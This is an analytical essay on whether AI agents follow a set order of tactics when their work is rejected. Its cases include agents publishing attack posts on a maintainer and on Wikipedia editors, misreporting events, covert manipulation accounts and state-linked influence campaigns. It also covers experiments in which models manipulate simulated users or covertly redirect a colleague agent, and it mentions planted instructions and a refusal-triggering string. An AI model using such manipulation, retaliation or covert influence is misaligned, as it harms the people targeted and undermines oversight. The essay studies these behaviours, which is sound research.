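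Shambaugh's odds are sensible as a judgement about the attack, but they shouldn't be quoted as the odds that the sequence was autonomous. Even if the agent wrote the first post entirely by itself, the operator admits to stepping in afterwards, which could have shaped everything that followed.

### Was the order planned?

"Two Hours of War" is the best evidence for a plan, because it gives the agent's intentions before the later posts existed. Under "Next Steps", Rathbun wrote that it would:

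1. monitor whether Shambaugh responded or "doubles down";
2. consider appealing to matplotlib's maintainers if the gatekeeping continued;
3. keep contributing to open source;
4. document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

This is a plan for a campaign, with a goal beyond one pull request and escalation to a wider audience if the first attempt fails. But it includes neither an apology nor a plea. Rathbun's next known post about the dispute went against the plan, since the agent apologised in front of the maintainers it had thought of appealing to. If Rathbun had decided on accusation, apology and plea in advance, the plan was a natural place to mention them, particularly as the agent was candid enough to use the heading "Counterattack".

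The plea fits the plan better, because an essay about being silenced for what one is could serve as part of a case for AI contributor rights. Rathbun may have been following the plan's fourth step, with the apology as an interruption. The plan would have had to survive from one session to the next for this to happen, and according to the persona file, the agent wakes up fresh each time. The blog could have served as a memory, because its files were in a repository that the agent could read, but nobody has shown that the agent went back and read them.

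Convention could also explain the list. The operator had asked for posts that reflected on the work, and "Next Steps" is a standard heading in such reports. A model that has written "What I Learned" and "Obstacles" will often add "Next Steps" whether or not its later actions depend on it. The list shows that the agent produced a plan, but it is only weak evidence that the plan guided what the agent did.

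### Reaction, instruction and imitation

The apology looks like a reaction to the maintainers' responses. The phrase "You're right" only makes sense as a reply, and by then one maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, had explained that reviewers' time is scarce and that the project expected the person running an agent to check its code first. Shambaugh had also written a long response, partly for the benefit of future agents. Rathbun probably would not have posted the same apology if the maintainers had instead thanked it and reopened the pull request.

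Shambaugh found that Rathbun's active hours seemed to reflect when people in the United States were online, because so much of what it did was a response to them. That makes reaction a good default explanation for its behaviour, though it doesn't show that any particular post was a reaction.

The operator's message complicates this, because if it arrived before the apology, the apology was partly directed, though only loosely. "You should act more professional" is more than a goal, because it is an instruction to change manner. But it doesn't mention apologising, and an agent could also have followed it by saying nothing more, so the agent itself would have chosen to apologise. The same message could then have supplied the grievance in the plea, in which case the operator would have influenced both posts without asking for either.

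Rathbun later gave a different version of the guidance. In a comment on its website's repository, it said that after the matplotlib incident it had been told to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". The operator insists that all they said about the negative feedback was "you should act more professional". The agent may have been paraphrasing or referring to a later message, or the operator may have given more instructions than they admit. Rathbun's comment isn't reliable either, since it also says the agent was deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", its own name and account. Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment.

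Several things could have triggered the plea. Longterm Wiki reports that a second project, the chemistry library PySCF, had also flagged Rathbun's account, and that a maintainer there suggested blocking it. An essay about being silenced would be a fairly direct response to that. The hostile reception of the attack or the operator's message could also have prompted the plea.

Imitation could have influenced all of the posts. A reader of Shambaugh's first account described the attack as a generic "callout" post with the details filled in. Like other posts of that kind, it opens with a grievance, lists the target's past conduct, attributes motives to him and asks the community to pick a side. Developers have published such posts about maintainers for decades, so a model's training data would have included many. The plea also belongs to a familiar genre, the essay by an outsider whom a community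 has rejected, and the agent ended it with a speech borrowed from a film.

This shows that the agent imitated kinds of writing. The case offers no good way to tell whether it also imitated a sequence of posts, because Rathbun always had an audience and something left to gain.

The operator's use of several models makes the order of the posts even harder to interpret. They say they switched between models from different companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Nobody outside knows which model wrote which post. One model may have written the attack and a milder one the apology, in which case the tactic changed because the model did. That order wouldn't be planned, and it would be only partly a reaction to criticism, because the first model might have answered the same criticism with another attack.

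Other people's text could also have reached the blog or the agent. The operator posted their statement on Rathbun's blog, so the agent didn't write everything there, and outsiders could propose changes to the site through its repository. According to readers who commented on Shambaugh's posts, people filled the agent's repositories with attempts to plant instructions, along with a string that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. Much of this probably happened after the story spread, and there is no evidence that it shaped any of the four posts. But an agent that reads the comments it receives for feedback will also read instructions planted in them, so a stranger's instruction might explain a later change in its tone.

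The best explanation of the evidence is that the agent wrote the attack in reaction to the closure, under a persona file that encouraged a fight, and then apologised in reaction to criticism, possibly with prompting from the operator. The plea is the least certain step. Rathbun may have planned all three posts, but the only plan it is known to have written points to a different sequence.

Even a complete record of this case would describe only one run of one agent, on a mixture of models from early 2026. Nobody can restart Rathbun from the same files, give it a polite reply and see whether it still apologises. The order also depends on which posts one picks. The blog had 26 posts between 8 and 12 February, and people singled out these four because they made a story. It is unclear how often such an order would turn up by chance. One case also cannot show how common this behaviour is, since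 an agent that accepted a closed pull request and moved on to the next bug would not have made the news.

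## Other agents and covert accounts observed in public

If Rathbun's posts followed an order that language models tend to produce, other agents in similar trouble should produce it too. Two agents that posted under their own names left enough of a record to compare. A Wikipedia administrator blocked one, and the other published a plea for help when its computer seemed to stop working. Covert accounts, which pose as ordinary people for whoever runs them, have published far more, but it is rarely possible to tell which posts any one reader saw and in what order.

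### Tom, the agent blocked from Wikipedia

Tom is an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that helps its operator, Bryan Jacobs, with research and scheduling. Its blog says it runs on the program NanoClaw, while The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* says OpenClaw. In the first week of March 2026, Tom began editing Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist and created several articles, mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Jacobs set it to work there because "there was a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026).

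Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. Tom replied by disclosing what it was, and added a notice to its user page taking responsibility for checking its sources. It also discussed the warning in a conciliatory blog post dated 7 March, *Being Flagged* (tom-assistant, 2026). There, Tom called the warning "a reasonable response to a genuine pattern" and agreed that it should have disclosed earlier. It also defended its work, saying that it had checked each citation against databases of papers and that the editor who left the warning had not checked any.

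An editor then posted the string of characters that makes Claude models refuse to continue, and Tom stopped replying. An administrator blocked the account because Tom had been editing at scale without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*.

Several days later, the same administrator asked on the account's talk page what the agent had been for. Blocked users can usually still edit their own talk page, and Tom answered at length a day later. It gave its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect.

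Tom responded by complaining about that editor's conduct. It cited Wikipedia's rule on civility because the editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and the rule on harassment because of the string. It also argued that asking who its operator was was a personal attack on him. Because of the block, Tom couldn't take the complaint to the noticeboard where administrators handle such matters, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider doing so. Tom had supported its accusation with an appeal to authority, and was now escalating by trying to get other people to act against the editor. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page.

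On 12 March Tom published *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant, 2026) on its blog. The post starts by conceding that the block was "Fair". It then names two editors by their usernames and presents their questions as an interrogation about whether Tom was "real enough" to have chosen its own articles. It ends with an appeal for sympathy: "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." As The Wikipedian points out, the post leaves out the conduct complaint, so someone who read only the blog wouldn't know what Tom had been doing just before it lost access. Tom also posted about the affair on Moltbook, where another agent offered sympathetic advice.

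Tom's overall order was concession, accusation and an appeal for sympathy, whereas Rathbun began with the accusation and apologised afterwards. Two cases are limited evidence, but they count against the idea that agents follow one fixed script when people reject their work. Both agents ended by complaining of being silenced, but this isn't strong evidence of a shared habit. Tom really couldn't reply on Wikipedia, and it may have picked up the theme when it wrote about Rathbun a month earlier.

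The sequence also depends on who labels the posts. The headline of 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes Tom's posts as "angry", and IBTimes UK calls them "furious". *The Interrogation* reads as more hurt than angry, and it grants that even a hostile question was fair to ask. A coder who followed the headlines would label it an accusation, and the sequence would no longer include the sympathy appeal.

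Tom's own version is not a safe guide to the order of events either. *The Interrogation* reads as if the editor posted both strings after the administrator's question, but The Wikipedian puts one of them before the block. Gizmodo quotes Tom as saying it had "been editing for weeks" before anyone flagged it, although its Wikipedia account was only days old. The talk page is better evidence because Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit.

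#### Whether Tom planned the order

In February, Jacobs had asked Tom what it would do in a similar situation, where someone closed one of its pull requests because it wasn't human. Tom answered in *What Would I Do If Someone Rejected My PR For Being AI?* (tom-assistant, 2026) that it would accept the decision gracefully, ask for feedback, and build a record with projects that welcome AI work. It might then write a constructive post about how AI contributors can earn trust, but not one that said "This maintainer wronged me".

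Tom followed the first step of its plan, but a month after writing the plan, it published something close to the post it had ruled out. Either the plan was no longer in the model's context by then, or it never had much influence on what the agent did. Jacobs had asked the question just after the Rathbun scandal, and models tend to give responsible answers to such questions. Tom's plan, like Rathbun's list of next steps, is a reason not to treat an agent's published intentions as a forecast.

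Reaction explains the order better than a planned campaign does, since almost every step came after a specific event. Tom disclosed its identity after a warning, wrote its long answer after a question, and complained after an editor posted the string. Its silence between the block and the administrator's question also seems to support this, because an agent running a campaign would have had no reason to wait for someone to speak to it. But the string may have caused the silence. The editor Tom had accused looked through Tom's code on GitHub and found that Jacobs had changed the code between the two uses of the string, which could be why the second use failed.

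If so, the operator made the second half of the sequence possible without asking for any of it. Jacobs had also loosened the controls on the blog. In February, Tom wrote that each post waited 24 to 48 hours, that only a human could publish, and that Jacobs had to review any post naming specific people. By 6 March, the day of the first flag, Jacobs had removed the wait because he trusted the agent's judgement, according to *Behavioral Circuit Breakers for AI Agents* (tom-assistant, 2026). In that post, Tom wrote that it would still slow down before publishing anything that named a person or reacted to events of the last few hours, and listed "reactive publishing" as a way agents can go wrong. Six days later, Tom published a post naming two editors it had just been arguing with.

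An investigator could easily get the operator's role wrong. On 17 March, the blog's front page, *Tom's Notes* (tom-assistant, 2026), still mentioned the waiting period. The description of the blog's code repository, *Tom's Blog* (tom-assistant), still listed a review by Jacobs before publication. Someone who relied on these pages would conclude that he had approved *The Interrogation*.

Jacobs may have done more than approve the post. He told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that Tom write about its experience. On the public evidence, he may have chosen the subject, but the tactics were probably the agent's. A suggestion to write about Wikipedia could explain why the post exists, but not why it concedes the block, criticises the editors and ends on silence. Gizmodo therefore went too far in concluding that this was another bot performing at its owner's request.

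As with Rathbun's blog, picking out the relevant posts makes the sequence look neater than it was. The index of Tom's blog lists 42 posts up to 17 March, and only four of the titles are clearly about this dispute. One of these, "The Refusal String Attack", comes between *Being Flagged* and *The Interrogation*, so Tom seems to have begun accusing people on its blog before it wrote the plea. Most of the other titles suggest notes on memory, Moltbook and fixing code, so anyone following the blog would have seen a work diary that occasionally mentioned a quarrel.

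Even so, this is one of the better records for studying order, because some editors followed both the talk page and the blog, so they could see most of the sequence. Like the Rathbun case, it can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because agents that go quiet get little attention. On 19 March, Wikipedia editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings while editing a range of articles. It simply stopped, and editors blocked it.

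### Gemini's plea for help in AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment run by the organisation AI Digest. Agents built on models from several companies use their own computers, talk in shared chatrooms and work for days or weeks on goals that the organisers set. In the summer of 2025 they competed to sell products such as T-shirts.

On 9 July, the agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro posted "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish a page. *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) reproduces the opening, in which the agent called the post "a message in a bottle" and hoped that someone from AI Digest or the Village community would see it. A longer extract appears in Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*. The agent wrote that it was "paralyzed" and that its competitors were pulling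 further ahead. It appealed for sympathy but also shifted the blame from its own strategy and effort to "a fundamentally broken environment".

*I'm Gemini. I sold t-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, written in the agent's voice with notes by the organisers, describes the events just before the plea. Gemini's terminal and then its browser seemed to stop working. At 20:08 the agent had trouble with Gmail, and at 20:15 it published the plea. According to the organisers' notes, most of the "bugs" were the agent's own mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place or filling in forms incorrectly, although the terminal software did have a fault at one point. Gemini had also emailed the helpdesk before it published anything, but it ignored the helpdesk's reply.

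The agent made a private request and then a public plea. This would be a clear case of escalation if the private request had failed, but someone had already offered help. If the agent had made the plea because it expected to get help that way, it should have checked its email first. Seven minutes is plenty of time for a model to plan, but the plea, written in the style of a castaway's letter, looks more like a reaction to the latest error on the screen.

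The case comes close to a test for imitation, in which an agent keeps pleading when it has nothing left to gain. After the administrators had answered Gemini, it wrote that it couldn't contact them. However, Gemini often misclicks and may never have opened the reply. If so, its context would not have shown that anyone had answered, and a plea would have made sense.

Nobody is known to have told the agent to write the plea. Carrigan wonders whether it is the first well-documented case of a language model publicly posting a message without being directly told to. The organisers had set the goal of selling products, and the agent turned to pleading when it couldn't make progress. The plea worked in a sense, since the organisers repaired its computer and talked with it, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. An agent that recorded this success in its memory might plead sooner next time, although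 there is no sign that Gemini did so.

In 2026, Gemini published the "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which it claimed to have "irrefutable proof" that a hostile adversary was working against it through the system. On 22 June, the organisers asked the other agents in the Village to help Gemini. Gemini ran some basic network tests, which contradicted its theory, and withdrew the claim that afternoon, as AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes.

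Almost a year separates the plea from the accusation, and the agent worked on other goals in between. The retraction came only after the organisers had assigned the whole Village to help it. Someone who read the three posts without their dates could easily see them as a planned campaign.

Gemini also wrote so much that an observer could find almost any order in its posts by choosing the right ones. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* counts 43,181 messages in 419 days. A summary on that page, written by another model, describes the agent's signature habit as posting nearly identical "I will wait" messages hundreds of times. The agent usually responded to setbacks by repeating itself rather than changing tactics.

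### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Covert accounts avoid some of these difficulties when researchers run them, because the goal is known and the full set of posts may become public. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user whose view changes awards a "delta" to the commenter who changed it. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment until it was over. After they objected, Reddit banned the accounts and let the moderators release the comments.

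In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the released archive of 1,532 comments by 33 accounts on 1,515 threads. In 67.2% of the comments, the account claimed an identity for itself or referred to the other person's, for example by presenting itself as a trauma counsellor or mentioning the age or politics of the person it was answering. The accounts disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93.3% of comments and agreed or conceded something in 72.6%.

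Given these last two figures, at least 65.9% of all comments must have contained both a concession and disagreement (93.3 + 72.6 − 100). So in at least about two-thirds of comments, an account put in one comment of around 226 words what the bird-map agent spread over separate posts.

The moves could therefore follow an order within a single comment, for instance if the accounts usually conceded a point before attacking the rest. Jaidka and Ahmed mention concession followed by rebuttal as one possible structure, but they report only how often each move occurs. Their data could probably also show the order, because they told the language model that labeled the comments to copy out the exact words of each move, and the position of those words would show which move came first.

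The labels seem fairly reliable, though the checks varied in strictness. Two people closely reviewed the model's labels for cognitive biases, such as generalising from a vivid example, and mostly agreed with them. For disagreement and concession, Jaidka and Ahmed relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme on the same forum.

The high rate of disagreement partly reflects the forum, where people ask others to challenge their views. But Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier work in which human commenters there agreed about as often as they disagreed. They also found that 74.8% of the AI comments appealed to outside sources, while most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. These comparisons use different samples of threads, so differences in topic could explain some of the gap.

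The selection process makes the comments harder to interpret. For each post, the system generated sixteen candidate replies, another language model compared them in a tournament, and the system published the winner after a random delay. The archive therefore contains only the winning replies, which may differ from what the writing models usually produced. If the tournament selected for replies that conceded a point before disagreeing, such replies would be common in the archive even if they were rare among the candidates.

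The same method could create a sequence that no model had planned. If an operator used it for every post in a long dispute, and the judge chose an apology whenever the latest replies were hostile, the posts might run from accusation to apology even though each was chosen separately. To explain the order, an investigator would need the rejected candidates as well as the posts. The random delay would also remove most of the information in the post times.

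The experiment produced almost no sequences of comments aimed at the same audience. There are only 17 more comments than threads, so at most 17 threads received more than one comment, and around 99% received exactly one. Each account wrote 46 comments on average, but nearly every comment answered a different person and tried to change a different opinion. Some regular readers may have come across the same account several times, but they would have seen it argue about unrelated subjects.

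The archive also doesn't identify which model or instructions produced each comment. In two of the conditions, the researchers used three models from different companies, and one of those conditions tailored replies to the user's inferred age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. For a third condition, they trained a model on comments that had won deltas. As with Rathbun, a change of tactic could therefore come from a change of model. These systems replied to individual posts and weren't agents pursuing a goal over several days, so the lack of longer sequences isn't evidence that such agents wouldn't produce them.

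### Agent-run campaigns linked to Iran, China and Israeli groups

In 2026, agents came closer to running whole influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shift what a public believes or does. On 18 September, The New York Times reported on campaigns that US officials and researchers had traced to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The operators built their agents on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026), hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts on politics and current events, and coordinated their messages.

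The Iranian campaign's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities. They posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised the Republican Party. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) reports that nearly 80,000 people followed them during the first half of the year and that the campaigns were described as relatively crude.

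IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts that commented on the upcoming Israeli elections, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, denied that this was an influence campaign and called it defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said the company bought 10,000 accounts and had autonomous agents control them, and that the agents commented on posts to boost engagement but had little success.

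US officials said that agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. Their statement is not evidence that the agents used tactics in a particular order, such as following an accusation with an apology. The Jerusalem Post and The Express Tribune describe themes and numbers of accounts, but neither follows a single account from one post to the next. IntelEye's posts for and against Netanyahu might have come from accounts that changed sides, or from separate accounts that each kept to one side.

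A reactive sequence is still possible. Meta had warned in a report the month before that people were building AI into automated systems that could produce, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement. A system that adapts its content to the response could change tactics after a post fails. Operators could also decide the order themselves. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. If agents followed a doctrine with an accusation first and an appeal for sympathy later, the sequence would be directed, even if no person approved the individual posts.

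DiResta also cautions that although generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, it remains uncertain whether they change public opinion. The Iranian accounts' follower count doesn't resolve this, since people may follow an account for its memes without adopting its politics. Similarly, if investigators found that hundreds of accounts had used the same sequence, this would suggest a shared cause, such as common instructions or a common model, but not that the sequence had persuaded anyone.

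The table sets out how much each record reveals about the order of tactics.

| Record | Posts per audience | Known goal | Known operator input | Evidence of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, March 2026 | Several on one talk page; about four blog posts on the dispute | Add missing articles to Wikipedia; unclear after the block | Set the general task, removed the blog's waiting period, changed the code, and may have suggested a post | Fairly good; concession came before accusation and plea, and most steps followed a specific event |
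| Gemini 2.5 Pro, July 2025 | One email to the helpdesk, then one public plea | Sell products, then get help | Set the sales goal; no known instruction to plead | Good for the two steps, but the agent had ignored an offer of help |
| Zurich accounts, 2024–25 | One comment in about 99% of threads | Change the view of the person who started the thread | Wrote the instructions and set up the choice among sixteen candidates | Almost none across comments; possible within a comment |
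| Accounts linked to Iran and China, 2026 | Unclear | Iran: spread criticism of the Republican Party among Americans; China: unclear | Built and deployed the agents; day-to-day instructions unclear | None for tactics, only for stages of the work |
| IntelEye accounts, 2026 | Unclear | Disputed: influence on election debate, or defensive research | Bought the accounts and gave agents control | None |

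## Experiments on the order of tactics in conversations and a shared forum

Experimenters can set an agent's goal, record every step and repeat the encounter hundreds of times, which nobody could do in the cases of Rathbun and Tom. Two experiments from 2026 bear on the order of tactics. In one, researchers tracked the tactics that models used from turn to turn in short conversations, and in the other, an agent used forum posts to draw a colleague away from its research. In both, the researchers told the model to influence someone, so the results give some idea of what a model does once it has such a goal but can't show how often agents start a campaign by themselves.

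### A staged order in short conversations

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 invented scenarios in which a person asks an AI assistant for help. The scenarios cover emotional support, life planning, purchases, public controversies and decisions where the rules are unclear. Another model, GPT-4o, played the person in all 13,000 four-turn conversations.

The tested model received a hidden target and a description of the simulated person's weaknesses. Before each reply, it had to write down what state the person was in, whether its last strategy had worked and what it would try next. The person saw only the reply. GPT-4o was also the judge. It read both the replies and the private reasoning and scored 15 manipulative tactics from 0 to 10.

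Thirteen of the 15 tactics appeared. In the early turns, models more often blurred the question, agreed with the person's mistaken views, or reframed an outside problem as the person's oversensitivity. They appealed to false authority, made up facts and pretended to concede points mostly in the middle turns. Attempts to make the person dependent on the assistant came mainly towards the end, as did emotional blackmail, which uses guilt or fear to make someone give in. Yue and colleagues conclude that models first control how the problem is defined, then shape the facts, and finally apply emotional pressure.

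This loosely resembles the bird-map campaign, which went from blame to a concession to an emotional appeal. Of the 15 tactics, the feigned concession is closest to an apology because it includes admitting a minor mistake to gain goodwill. But the blame in these conversations falls on the person reading, not on a third party such as the encyclopedia's editors. The list also has no sympathy appeal. A model using emotional blackmail warns that others will suffer, whereas the bird-map agent presented itself as the victim.

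### Whether any single conversation followed the order

The timing result pools all the conversations, so it can show an order that no single conversation follows in full. Suppose that, of 300 conversations, 100 contain only obfuscation, in the first turn, another 100 contain only a fabricated fact, in the second turn, and the rest contain only emotional blackmail, in the fourth. The averages would show all three stages, although no conversation had more than one.

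The real conversations weren't that extreme. In three of the five kinds of scenario, the judge found more than five tactics per conversation on average, enough to cover most of the sequence. But emotional blackmail and each of the middle-stage tactics averaged less than 1 point out of 10. The three most common tactics, which averaged more than 3 points each, were excessive flattery and empathy, pretending to share the person's aims, and posing as neutral. None of these is part of the staged account, yet a typical conversation may have consisted mostly of them from start to finish.

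Pooling different kinds of conversation could also produce the pattern. Models encouraged dependence most often in the emotional-support scenarios, while false authority and fabrication were more common in scenarios about purchases, life planning and public controversies. If manipulation tends to start later in emotional-support conversations, pooling them with the others would make the emotional tactics appear last. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest manipulation scores, so the pooled timing may mostly reflect those four models.

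Some of the order may come from the definitions. A model can hardly make a concession before there is a disagreement, so concessions are unlikely in the first turn. One sign of encouraging dependence is withholding a concrete solution for at least two turns in a row, so the judge couldn't find that sign in the first turn alone. The judge was also told that a tactic might begin in the first turn and take effect in the third, which may well have made it more likely to find a build-up. Yue and colleagues could have removed this cue by having the judge label single turns in random order.

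The labels are rough. The judge was told to identify as many tactics as possible in each turn and not to give a score of 0 lightly. Human annotators scored 1,680 conversations, and their total scores, adjusted for each person's scoring habits, correlated with the judge's at 0.459. That is moderate agreement about how manipulative a conversation was overall. The timing result depends on identifying the turn in which a tactic appeared, and the correlation doesn't show that people and the judge would agree on that.

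Yue and colleagues also examined which pairs of tactics occurred in the same conversation, but they ignored the order within each pair. They could use their existing data to count the conversations in which an early tactic is followed by a middle one and then a late one.

### What made the models change tactic

Even if many conversations followed the staged order, the models might have been reacting to the simulated person. GPT-4o played this person, with instructions to treat the assistant's replies critically and to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% when the assistant targeted a weakness. Doubt in the second turn could lead a model to cite an authority, and hesitation in the fourth could lead it to press harder. The prompt also required the model to assess before every reply whether its last strategy had worked, which encourages it to choose tactics in response to the person.

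It would be useful to check the simulated person against real people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 255 people each had a four-turn conversation with GPT-5 and reported their beliefs during it. Their beliefs changed in varied ways within a single conversation, so a simulated person with a fixed chance of wavering is probably too uniform.

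Some evidence suggests that reaction isn't the whole explanation. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that the user's conversational style had fairly little influence on which type of strategy a model chose. The topic and the choice of model mattered much more, and models turned to emotional strategies when the topic was emotionally sensitive. But models might still react to the content of what a user says. A model might treat a polite refusal and a rude one alike and still respond differently to an agreement.

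An experiment's design can also cause a model to change tactics. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the software offered the model three randomly chosen tactics each turn and encouraged it to vary its selection, so its changes of tactic are poor evidence of what a model would do on its own. The prompt used by Yue and colleagues is a milder case, since it requires the model to say what it will try next, which may encourage it to try something new.

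The operator's instructions can change a model's tactics, especially those it uses late in a conversation. Yue and colleagues ran another 4,000 conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, with two kinds of added instruction. The first kind told the model to prioritize a certain outcome, such as steering the person towards one option or increasing the person's dependence. DeepSeek's average score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. Some of this was the model following its instructions, because dependence was one of the outcomes it had been told to pursue. The second kind called for objectivity and respect for the person's autonomy, and the two scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. GPT-5.4 was much less sensitive to the instructions, and the simulated person's resistance to it barely changed under either kind. With some models at least, whether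 a conversation ends with emotional tactics may therefore depend on how the operator words the goal.

The private reasoning might show whether a model had planned the order of its tactics, but Yue and colleagues used it only to score individual tactics. The closest of these to a plan is the feigned concession, which has two steps and requires the reasoning to record an intention to give way now and steer the person later. Its average score was low. Even a longer plan would need checking against the replies, since *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found that persuaders' stated plans overstated what their messages contained.

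It is also unclear whether the order made the conversations more persuasive. The judge's ratings of how well the simulated person resisted tended to be lower where its ratings of emotional blackmail were higher, with a correlation of −0.81. But the same judge produced both scores from the same text, and the analysis didn't compare one order with another.

### Redirecting a colleague through forum posts

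A four-turn chat lacks much of what makes a campaign, since one reader sees every message and the model pursues its goal in a single session. A forum experiment by Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, comes closer. They gave two research agents a shared workspace and asked both to study how to train a strong model using a weaker model's unreliable labels. Each agent had its own research direction. In some runs, one agent, the influencer, also had a hidden objective of getting the other agent to abandon its own direction for a particular alternative.

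The influencer could influence its colleague only by publishing findings on a forum that both agents could read. It couldn't message the colleague or penalise it. The agents took turns for up to 16 sessions, so the influencer had up to eight in which to post. Its instructions prohibited invented facts and required its posts to look like ordinary research to anyone who audited the forum later.

As in the bird-map campaign, each post could look harmless by itself. In one scenario, the colleague started with a promising but noisy result, and the influencer had to make it seem too weak to pursue. Such doubts are ordinary in research, so the influencer's purpose might become clear only after it had raised them several times.

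A model judge read the colleague's work and the forum, then scored from 0 to 1 how far the colleague had moved towards the influencer's preferred direction. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a pivot. Across all pairs of models, the hidden objective raised the pivot rate by 21.36 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the rate rose by 62 points from a baseline of 4%. The effect varied greatly with the pairing. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the rate by 67 points with Sonnet 4.6 as its colleague, but by only 4 with Grok 4.1 Fast. Some influencers, including GPT-5.4, had little or no clear effect on any colleague.

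Forum posts alone can therefore redirect another agent's work over several sessions. Smith and colleagues didn't present the same posts in a different order, so it is unclear whether the order contributed.

They did find that pivots were more common in longer runs. In a pilot, Sonnet 4.6 tried to influence its colleague, GPT-5.4 mini, which pivoted in 3 of 15 runs with a limit of 8 sessions and in 69 of 102 with a limit of 16. It pivoted in 2 of 3 runs at 32 sessions and 3 of 3 at 64, but these are too few runs to tell whether the effect levels off. With a limit of 8 sessions, the influencer gets four, the same number of turns that models had in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. Four-turn tests may therefore miss much of the influence a model could have in a longer campaign.

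Smith and colleagues think the influencer needs time to publish findings, see how the forum changes and reinforce its message, which would mean that later posts build on earlier ones. A rough calculation gives this some support. If each half of a 16-session run had an independent 20% chance of causing a pivot, the chance over the whole run would be 36% (1 − 0.8²), below the observed 68%. But the 20% rate at 8 sessions comes from only 15 runs. The true rate could be as high as 45%, which would give about 70% at 16 sessions even if later posts did not build on earlier ones. Longer runs may also show more pivots because the colleague needs time to act on a change of mind before the judge can detect it.

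### Whether the influencer devised a sequence

Smith and colleagues used two versions of the influencer's prompt. The goal-only version gave the objective and the rules but no method of persuasion. The other version added a sample post and five tactics:

- make the influencer's own direction look more promising;
- argue that the colleague's gains are within the range of measurement noise;
- present the new direction as the natural next step from the colleague's work;
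- cite other experiments as a sign that people are converging on it;
- repeat the same account across sessions.

The overall figure of 21.36 points combines the two versions, but the published numbers allow a rough comparison for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The 69 pivots in 102 runs appear to come from the version with the list. Subtracting them from the pair's combined total leaves about 60 pivots in 102 runs for the goal-only version. The gap of 9 percentage points could be due to chance. In this pairing, the influencer didn't need a list of tactics to be effective.

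The influencer may have been effective without using a sequence. The list doesn't order the tactics, and only repetition has to span several sessions. An influencer could make the same point in all eight sessions and succeed without changing tactic. Smith and colleagues had a model label the tactics in the influencer's posts and summarise the course of each run, so someone could use their records to study the order of tactics.

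*To Manipulate or Not* (2026) studied conversations between pairs of models. Telling one model to manipulate the other, without naming a tactic, produced no consistent gain in persuasion. A goal without a method was more useful in the forum experiment, and the results may differ because the two experiments used different comparisons. The model in the conversations seems to have been arguing for a position even without the extra instruction, whereas the comparison agent in the forum experiment was doing its own research and had no reason to change its colleague's mind.

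### Whether an effect lasts until the next post

The influencer's first post was still on the forum when its last one appeared, so the colleague could read them together. Human readers may see each post only once, in which case a later post can build on an earlier one only if the earlier one had some lasting effect on them.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) looked for lasting effects of manipulation by an AI. Each of 120 participants completed twelve tasks with responses from an AI. Some responses were neutral, while others used expert authority, emotional urgency, claims of majority support or appeals to the common good. The researchers assessed the effects immediately, after 24 hours and after a week. At one week, their index of persistence, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61 for authority, 0.57 for urgency, 0.49 for majority support, 0.47 for the common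 good and 0.32 for neutral responses. Only the difference from the neutral score, which was 0.29 for authority, could be an effect of manipulation.

If these figures are right, the effects can last through a campaign like the bird-map agent's, which took two days. Asif and colleagues also report that people recovered 28% more slowly after three or more manipulative interactions, which would favour a series of posts over a single one.

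But the design gives reasons for doubt. Participants saw every type of response in one session of about 40 minutes, so it would be hard to tell which type had caused any change that remained a week later. Nearly all of them presumably also had at least three manipulative interactions, so it is unclear who the comparison group was.

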